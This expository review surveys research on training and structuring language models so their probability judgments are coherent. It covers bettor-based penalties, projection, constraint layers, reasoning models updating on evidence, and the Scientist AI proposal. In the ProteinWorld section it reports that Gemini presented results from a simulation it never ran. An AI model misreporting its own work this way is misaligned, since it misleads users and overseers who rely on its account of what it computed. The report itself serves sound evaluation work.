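Imitation also requires a good teacher, and a model can successfully copy a bad one. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) compared Bayesian programs with a large language model as teachers in two guessing games. The language model's students had the lowest prediction errors because its behaviour was the most predictable. But the language model itself succeeded in only 0.2 percent of the training episodes in one game and 7.8 percent in the other.

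### Rewarding agreement between credences

None of these signals directly compares one of the model's credences with another. Betz and Richardson came closer to doing this by having their incoherent models write texts that expressed the models' own provisional beliefs and then train on those texts. The models' credences gradually became more coherent, although nobody had told them which claims were true. When Betz and Richardson introduced new evidence, continued self-training also helped the models adjust their other credences to fit it.

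Kim and colleagues found that a model's probabilities drift at first when it answers the same question repeatedly. To reduce this drift, they designed a loss that trains the model to start closer to where its probabilities would eventually settle.

1. The model answers a question several times in a row, with its earlier answers in the prompt. It does this in several independent runs.
2. Averaging over the runs gives the model's expected probabilities at an earlier and a later point in the sequence, such as the second and sixth answers.
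3. Training treats the later average as a fixed target and moves the earlier one towards it.

If the later average gives answer a the probability r(a) and the earlier one gives it s(a), the loss is

−Σₐ r(a) ln s(a).

For a fixed r, this is smallest when s = r. Kim and colleagues prove that if the KL divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, is always at most ε, the remaining predictable drift is at most a constant times √ε. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 therefore reduces this bound by a factor of 10.

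The training greatly reduced the drift in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Llama's accuracy hardly changed, but the effect on calibration was mixed. On a set of science questions, Llama's calibration error was 0.125 when the original model answered directly. After training, it was 0.085 when the prompt included five sample answers from the model and 0.194 when it included one.

The loss does not use correct answers, so it can stabilize a false belief as easily as a true one. A model could also satisfy it by giving every option in a four-way question a probability of 0.25, since those probabilities would never drift.

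Andrews proposes a penalty that would cover every kind of incoherence. A developer generates a set of claims whose logical relations are known by construction. The model gives a probability for each claim, and the arbitrage profit becomes the penalty. Different wordings of the same claim count as one claim, so the penalty would also apply to conflicts like the one between formal and informal prompts. The developer doesn't need to know which claims are true, so they can be about events that haven't happened yet.

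The bettor's stakes also show how to reduce the penalty. If the model has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, the bettor can sell it half a ticket on each and make a profit of 0.05 per unit of stake. Lowering either credence by 0.02 lowers the penalty by 0.01. More generally, training should lower the model's credences in claims on which the bettor sells tickets and raise its credences in claims on which the bettor buys them.

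Andrews suggests that a second model could search for the questions on which the first is most incoherent, but reports no training experiments. Andrews also warns against using the incoherence penalty as the only objective, because a coherent model can still have terrible beliefs.

### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy tested this kind of penalty with a bettor who could combine only two claims at a time. The first experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Some copies learned only the correct answers to factual questions. Others also received a penalty equal to the bettor's profit on two kinds of pairs:

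|p(claim) + p(negation) − 1| / 2

|p(claim in the Russian format) − p(claim in the English format)| / 2

The training made the second group far more coherent on new claims. The median profit from negation pairs was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the copies that had learned only facts. But two of the four runs lost accuracy as they became coherent, falling to chance on questions that required chaining comparisons.

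The penalty allows this because a model can reduce it to zero without knowing anything. The model can give every claim a credence of 0.5, or it can become certain of claims regardless of the evidence and deny their negations. Dragonevskiy found both kinds of collapse. The models were still learning the correct answers to factual questions, but no term in the training scored their credences in the bettor's claims.

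The second experiment added a penalty of 0.5 × (p − t)² whenever a claim in a bet had a known answer t, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. For the negation, the target was 1 − t. Dragonevskiy left claims about invented things unscored, because 0.5 is a reasonable credence when there is no evidence. The experiment also reduced the weight on the bettor's profit from 1 to 0.3, and each run kept the saved version that did best on a validation set.

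In the table of results, the column for the group trained without scoring averages four runs from the first experiment. The other two trained groups had ten runs each.

| Measure | Original model | Facts only | Facts and coherence | Facts, coherence and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Profit between formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
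| Accuracy on facts | 55% | 83% | 79% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chained comparisons | 73% | 94% | 70% | 91% |

Eight of ten runs with the scoring term met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance, and a ninth narrowly missed it. The lower weight on coherence can't fully explain this, because four other runs with the original weight also averaged 95 percent on chained comparisons. Choosing the best saved version may have helped, though, since the first experiment didn't include that step.

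A later experiment removed the coherence penalty but kept the scoring term. The median profit from negation was 0.118, better than with facts only but far worse than with both terms. The partial improvement makes sense because teaching a model that a claim is true and its negation false already makes the two credences agree. The scoring term did not improve consistency between formats, where the average profit was 0.137. The improvement in that consistency came from the coherence penalty, as expected from the two-author theorem.

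The results were weaker for the 7-billion-parameter model. Its profit from negation fell to zero, but the profit between formats fell only from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of the target. One of the four runs collapsed to 51 percent accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. In a follow-up, Dragonevskiy halved the weight on coherence in two runs and increased the weight on scoring in two others, and none of the four collapsed. So the larger model may just need different settings, though four runs are too few to establish that.

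Low incoherence is also harder to interpret in the 7-billion-parameter model, which was nearly certain about almost every kind of claim even before the training. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that some of the model's apparent coherence comes from this certainty.

In all of these runs, a person had specified which pairs of claims the bettor could use. Dragonevskiy also trained a small network to choose the bets. The network divided its money among four sets of bets that could guarantee a profit and four that couldn't, without being told which were which. It learned to put 75 percent of its money on the first four, up from about half. The language model trained against it became about as coherent as those in the earlier runs and was 84 percent accurate on facts, but only 74 percent accurate on chained comparisons. This is a first step towards finding conflicts that nobody has listed, but the network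 still chose from a short menu, and the training program already contained the logical relations behind each bet.

### Does coherence carry over to new claims?

Training is most useful if it also works on claims and relations it didn't include. In Dragonevskiy's second experiment, the bettor never used groups of three comparisons, such as "A is higher than B", "B is higher than C" and "A is higher than C". Even so, the average profit from such groups fell to 0.0015, compared with 0.0036 for the original model and 0.020 for the models that had learned only facts. These profits are small, but the improvement over the facts-only models appeared in all ten runs. In the first experiment, coherence didn't clearly improve on conjunctions, which the bettor also hadn't used. Dragonevskiy's explanation is that coherence spreads to new patterns that use the same words, such as "higher than", rather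 than to logic in general.

Changing the wording of the negation gave a similar result. Dragonevskiy repeated the training on Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and then replaced the Russian phrase for "it is not the case that" with one for "it is false that". The median profit was 0.005 with the new phrase, compared with 0.126 for copies that had learned only facts. With the original phrase, the median was almost exactly zero, so a little of the improvement depended on the wording. Even with the original phrase, the mean profit was 0.076, down from 0.221, so the model remained clearly incoherent about some claims.

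Other methods carried over to new tasks. Qiu and colleagues trained models only on flight recommendations, but the models also got better at recommending hotels and at choosing real products in a web shop, where an exact Bayesian program would be very hard to write. Kim and colleagues trained on one set of common-sense questions and reduced drift on two other sets. Sun and colleagues found that their improvements extended to error costs the model hadn't seen in training, and that some also extended to problems with a third option, to defer the decision. These results are encouraging, but none shows that a model has become coherent over a large set of related claims.

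The models in these experiments had about 1 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of late 2026. Dragonevskiy's claims all came from templates, so it is unknown whether the gains would extend to ordinary prose, where the logical relations between claims are often unclear. During training, the bettor could combine only two claims, so conflicts among three or more may remain.

Coherence may also not survive further training. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, learning facts alone raised accuracy from 55 to 83 percent but made the model's credences in related comparisons more than five times as exploitable. A developer who trained a model to be coherent and then taught it something else might have to repeat the coherence training.

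## Which works better, building coherence in or training for it?

Coherence training takes time and money, whereas projection needs no training. If projection improved a model's answers just as much, there would be little reason to train for coherence.

### Projection without training

Dragonevskiy tested projection on the small model from the previous section's experiments, before any training, using 206 held-out pairs of claims about real-world facts. Each pair was either a claim and its negation or the same claim in two formats. Projection raised the share of correct yes-or-no answers from 52.7 to 61.2 percent on the negation pairs, but lowered it from 50.0 to 46.8 percent on the two-format pairs.

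The drop is consistent with the theorem that projection improves the total Brier score whatever the truth is, because whether a yes-or-no answer is correct depends only on which side of 0.5 the credence falls. Suppose a true claim gets 0.55 in one format and 0.35 in the other. Projection changes both to 0.45, which improves the total Brier score from 0.625 to 0.605 but reduces the number of correct answers from one to zero.

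With pairs like these, projection changes a yes-or-no answer only if the two answers conflict, and then makes both match the more confident one. So the more confident answer was right more often than not when a claim conflicted with its negation, but wrong slightly more often than not when two formats conflicted. The drop in accuracy between formats was a dozen answers at most, so it may be due to chance.

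The two methods also measure distance differently, since the theorem uses squared distance and Dragonevskiy's program minimized the largest change to any credence. For a single pair both give the same result, so this doesn't explain the drop, but it can matter for larger sets. Suppose a model has credence 0.6 in rain, 0.5 in no rain and 0.3 in an unrelated claim that happens to be false. The first two credences must each change by 0.05. A program that minimizes only the largest change could also raise the third to 0.35, because that change is also 0.05. The total Brier score would then be 0.0275 worse than before.

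The copies trained for both facts and coherence were 85 percent accurate on new factual questions, slightly better than those that had learned only facts, so the coherence training did not reduce accuracy. Comparing that figure with projection's 61 percent would be unfair, because the trained copies had been taught facts and the model used for projection had not. A fairer test would project the answers of the copies that had learned only facts, but Dragonevskiy doesn't report one. Projection also made every pair exactly coherent, while the trained copies still allowed some profit between formats.

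### Layers and penalties for the same rules

Fairer comparisons exist for ordinary neural networks that choose labels. Ahmed and colleagues enforced the same rules with a constraint layer and with a training penalty called semantic loss. Both use the total probability that a network gives to permitted combinations of labels, which was 0.72 in the earlier example of cats and animals. The layer divides the probability of each permitted combination by this total, whereas the penalty trains the network to raise the total towards 1.

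The three tasks were to find the shortest route across a small grid with missing links, to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others, and to find the route that takes the least effort across a 12-by-12 map from the game Warcraft. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of answers that were completely correct, and the second is the percentage that obeyed the rules.

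| Method | Grid routes | Sushi rankings | Warcraft routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 5.6 / 7.0 | 1.0 / 2.7 | 55.0 / 56.9 |
| Penalty | 28.5 / 75.2 | 15.0 / 69.8 | 59.4 / 61.2 |
| Penalty that also rewards confidence | 30.1 / 91.6 | 18.2 / 96.0 | – |
| Layer | 37.6 / 100 | 20.8 / 100 | 78.2 / 100 |

The layer did best on every task, but the guarantee may not be the only reason. The layer can also represent correlations between labels, which the penalized networks treated as independent. On the Warcraft maps, however, it got 96.3 percent of individual labels right, compared with 97.7 percent for the other two methods.

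A penalty applied in training does not guarantee valid routes when the network is given a new map. Konathala and colleagues tested how much enforcement matters at that stage by using their layer, CASPER, only during training, only afterwards, or both. On maps of the same size, a network without the layer found the cheapest route 59.7 percent of the time. Adding the layer after training raised this to 78.3 percent, and using it throughout gave 78.7 percent. When the layer was used in training and then removed, the figure was 57.8 percent, and 39.5 percent of routes were invalid.

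Almost all of the benefit therefore came from enforcing the rules when the network was in use. This isn't quite a test of penalties, because a network trained with a layer that enforces the rules may come to depend on it, whereas a penalized network is trained without one.

A penalty adds computation only during training, whereas a layer also adds some to every answer. But semantic loss requires computing the same total probability during training as Ahmed and colleagues' layer, so complicated rules are difficult for both. Konathala and colleagues compared training times on sums of handwritten digits. With two digits, one pass through the training data took 4.1 seconds with Ahmed and colleagues' layer and 1.5 seconds with CASPER. With 16 digits, Ahmed and colleagues' layer exceeded the limit of 5 seconds per example. CASPER handled 1,024 digits in about four minutes per pass, roughly as fast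 as the fastest approximate method.

CASPER is fast partly because its guarantee is weaker and covers only the top-ranked labels. The time it needs to preprocess the rules can grow exponentially with the number of variables that restrict one another. All of these tasks also suit layers well because their rules were already known.

### Do reasoning models still need outside structure?

Nobody has written down the rules for most questions people ask a language model. But a model that reasons before answering might work out the rules and do the calculations itself. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this in October.

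They began with forecasting questions, using ten sets for each of three rules. Two were the familiar rules for negations and paraphrases, and the third was that a harder threshold should never have a higher probability. For almost every combination of model and rule, the model's answers in separate conversations broke the rule in more than half of the ten sets. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60 percent chance that Russia would control at least 70 percent of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80 percent chance that it would control at least 75 percent.

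When the earlier answers stayed in the conversation, the violation rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini. Gemma 4 31B, a newer Google model with downloadable weights, violated a rule in only one of the 30 sets. These rates count any violation, however small, so they measure how often the models were incoherent but not how badly. Each threshold set also had six questions, so an error in any of its 15 pairs counted as a failure.

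The main experiments tested how models learn from evidence. In a task called ProteinWorld, a model has to identify one of eight made-up proteins by choosing among six experiments. The model is given all the relevant probabilities, so Filbry and colleagues could compare its credences with the correct ones. In a version of 20 Questions about animals, they checked whether the model's updates followed from its own estimates of how likely each answer was.

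Without reasoning, every model updated badly. In both settings, the models' final probability for the right answer was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. Errors can build up in this kind of task because a model uses its current credences to choose its next experiment.

One example had four possible proteins, and the first measurement effectively ruled out two of them. That measurement was about 29 times as probable for one of the remaining proteins as for the other, so the correct credences were 0.967 and 0.033. Without reasoning, Gemma gave 0.643 and 0.357, which are in the right order but much too close together. With reasoning, it gave the correct credences.

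Reasoning also helped in general. Gemma performed as well as the Bayesian program in all six ProteinWorld experiments, and its updates in 20 Questions were mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic slips or calculations cut off by the token limit. But the models often spent thousands of tokens rechecking results that were already correct.

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no exact formula gave the probabilities, so the practical method was to estimate them by simulation. Gemini identified this method but couldn't run code, and it reported the results of a simulation it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it ruled out two proteins that were still possible. With access to Python, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples per protein. Here are its credences in one example.

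| Condition | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 0.102 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.847 |
| Told not to simulate | 0.546 | 0.454 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning and code | 0.372 | 0.214 | 0.148 | 0.266 |
| Correct credences | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.162 | 0.261 |

All of Gemini's answers sum to 1, so a coherence test on these four claims would not have detected the invented simulation. The zeros are especially harmful because conditionalizing on later evidence can never raise a credence of 0.

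Gemini's program calculated a score for each protein and divided each score by the total, so its output was coherent by construction. In effect, the model had learned to build its own structure for one question. This ability could give language models some of the advantages of built-in enforcement on questions that no engineer anticipated, but nobody checks the structure before the model uses it.

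Choudhury and colleagues found that BED-LLM, which calculates credences outside the language model, greatly helped older models. Filbry and colleagues tested whether it is still useful by comparing it with a single prompt on 20 Questions, using three reasoning models from 2026. The prompt told the model to list animals that were still possible, estimate how informative each of up to ten questions would be, and ask the best one. The prompt worked as well as BED-LLM, and sometimes better.

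Filbry and colleagues conclude that reasoning models may no longer need such a strict outside structure. Their evidence is that the models guessed just as many animals, but this doesn't show that the models' credences were coherent. The prompt told the models to return only a question, so they never had to state any credences. The evidence also comes from a single game, played within one conversation.

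Filbry and colleagues still recommend keeping an explicit belief state, a stored record of the system's current credences, though they leave building such a system to future work. The record would help keep answers consistent between conversations, where the models did worst, and would let people inspect the credences while the system was working. Papamarkou and colleagues give another reason to keep a belief state. A short summary can replace the full history of an agent's work, which limits the memory and computation the agent needs.

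### A world model with learned inference

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a mixed design called Scientist AI, which would explain evidence instead of pursuing goals. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes its two parts. A world model forms hypotheses and estimates their probabilities by Bayesian inference, and an inference machine uses these to answer questions, giving several possible answers and the probability of each. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), acknowledged that the approach would require advances in efficient Bayesian machine learning. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is now developing it. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the central component's only aim is to model the world accurately and neutrally.

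*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) describes the design in more detail. The design starts with a prior distribution over causal models, which are programs that describe how some facts depend on others. Conditioning this prior on a fixed set of data gives one distribution over all the statements the system might have to assess. This target is coherent by definition, but calculating it exactly would usually take far too much computation.

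The system's answers come from the Predictor, which includes a neural network that learns to approximate the target. Bengio and colleagues accept that in practice it "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution". So the coherence of the answers is learned, even though the target is perfectly coherent.

The Predictor can answer in two ways. In the fast way, the network gives a probability directly. In the slow way, another learned component, the Explainer, proposes relevant intermediate statements. The network estimates their probabilities, and the Predictor averages over whether they are true. In the earlier example of the textile plant, the Explainer might propose that the newspaper is careful. Averaging over whether this is true would give the plant a 0.307 chance of closing.

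The Predictor calculates the slow answer from its parts, so the answer agrees with them apart from sampling error. But the fast answer might be 0.35, and a different intermediate statement might lead to 0.28. Training penalizes these inconsistencies but doesn't guarantee that they disappear.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor's answers would approach the target with enough computation. For things that nobody could observe or deduce, such as another person's thoughts, they claim only that the Predictor would correctly judge whether the target probability is within a given range. Both claims are about the limit of increasing computation, so they can't be used to estimate how incoherent a system of a particular size would be. For high-stakes decisions, Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend leaving a margin for error and withholding an answer when the uncertainty is too large.

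Scientist AI might avoid the problem in Dragonevskiy's two-author theorem, where a model's credence in a claim depends on the style of the question. Its training data would distinguish facts from people's assertions of them. A text that denies a claim would be converted into the observation that a particular author denied it, and the network would separately estimate whether the claim is true. Asking about the claim would then no longer mean asking what some author would write. But Bengio and colleagues specify only what this conversion must achieve, without giving an algorithm, and they report no experiments, so it is too early to say whether Scientist AI would be more coherent than a language model trained in another way.

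### Comparing the approaches

The table compares built-in and learned enforcement on six criteria. The second column covers layers, projection and outside calculation, so not every entry applies equally to all three.

| Criterion | Built in | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of guarantee | Complete for the specified claims, if the method is exact | None |
| Accuracy | Often better when the rules are right, worse when they are wrong | Can improve along with coherence, but some training runs collapse |
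| Computing cost | Extra work for each answer, and too much for some sets of rules | Mostly paid during training, though reasoning adds to each answer |
| Open-ended language | Somebody or something must first turn it into claims | Works directly on text, but with little evidence beyond templates and short tasks |
| New kinds of question | Need new rules, but not always new training | Some improvement carries over |
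| Ease of audit | People can read the rules | People can only test samples of answers |

Building coherence in makes the most sense when a system has a fixed set of claims, the rules are known and errors would do serious harm. Konathala and colleagues give the example of software that recommends combinations of medicines and must never include a pair known to be dangerous together. Engineers can inspect the rules before anyone uses the system. The experiment with CASPER after training suggests that they can also add a rule, without retraining the network, if doctors discover another dangerous pair.

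Tests can't provide the same assurance about a trained model. If a model passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3 percent of similar questions. A system that answers a million questions a day could still fail on up to about 3,000 of them. The tests also provide little evidence about questions of a different kind.

Training has the advantage when nobody can list the claims in advance. If a user asks an assistant only whether it will rain tomorrow, a program has to choose related questions and ask the model those too before it can repair the answer. Adding just the negation doubles the number of model calls, while a trained model can give a more coherent answer in one call. Training can also teach a model facts and better ways to reason, whereas projection can only reconcile answers that the model already gives.

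Results with reasoning models strengthen this case. ProteinWorld used invented names and newly generated probabilities, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers, yet the best ones updated almost perfectly. Structure added from outside the model can also become outdated quickly. Filbry and colleagues note that the models BED-LLM had helped were only one to two years old when newer ones did as well without it.

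Developers can combine the approaches by training a model to be coherent and then checking its important answers. Dragonevskiy proposes a fixed program that looks for profitable bets against an answer and related answers, and has the system decline to answer if it finds any. This program would be separate from the bettor used in training, because a model may have learned to guard against that bettor's usual bets while remaining vulnerable to others.

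Such checks can also find mistakes in how researchers read a model's credences. In an early run of Dragonevskiy's experiments, one answer option was a Cyrillic letter that was also the first token of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the model's apparent answers. A filter meant to exclude unreliable readings missed the error, but bets between formats revealed it.
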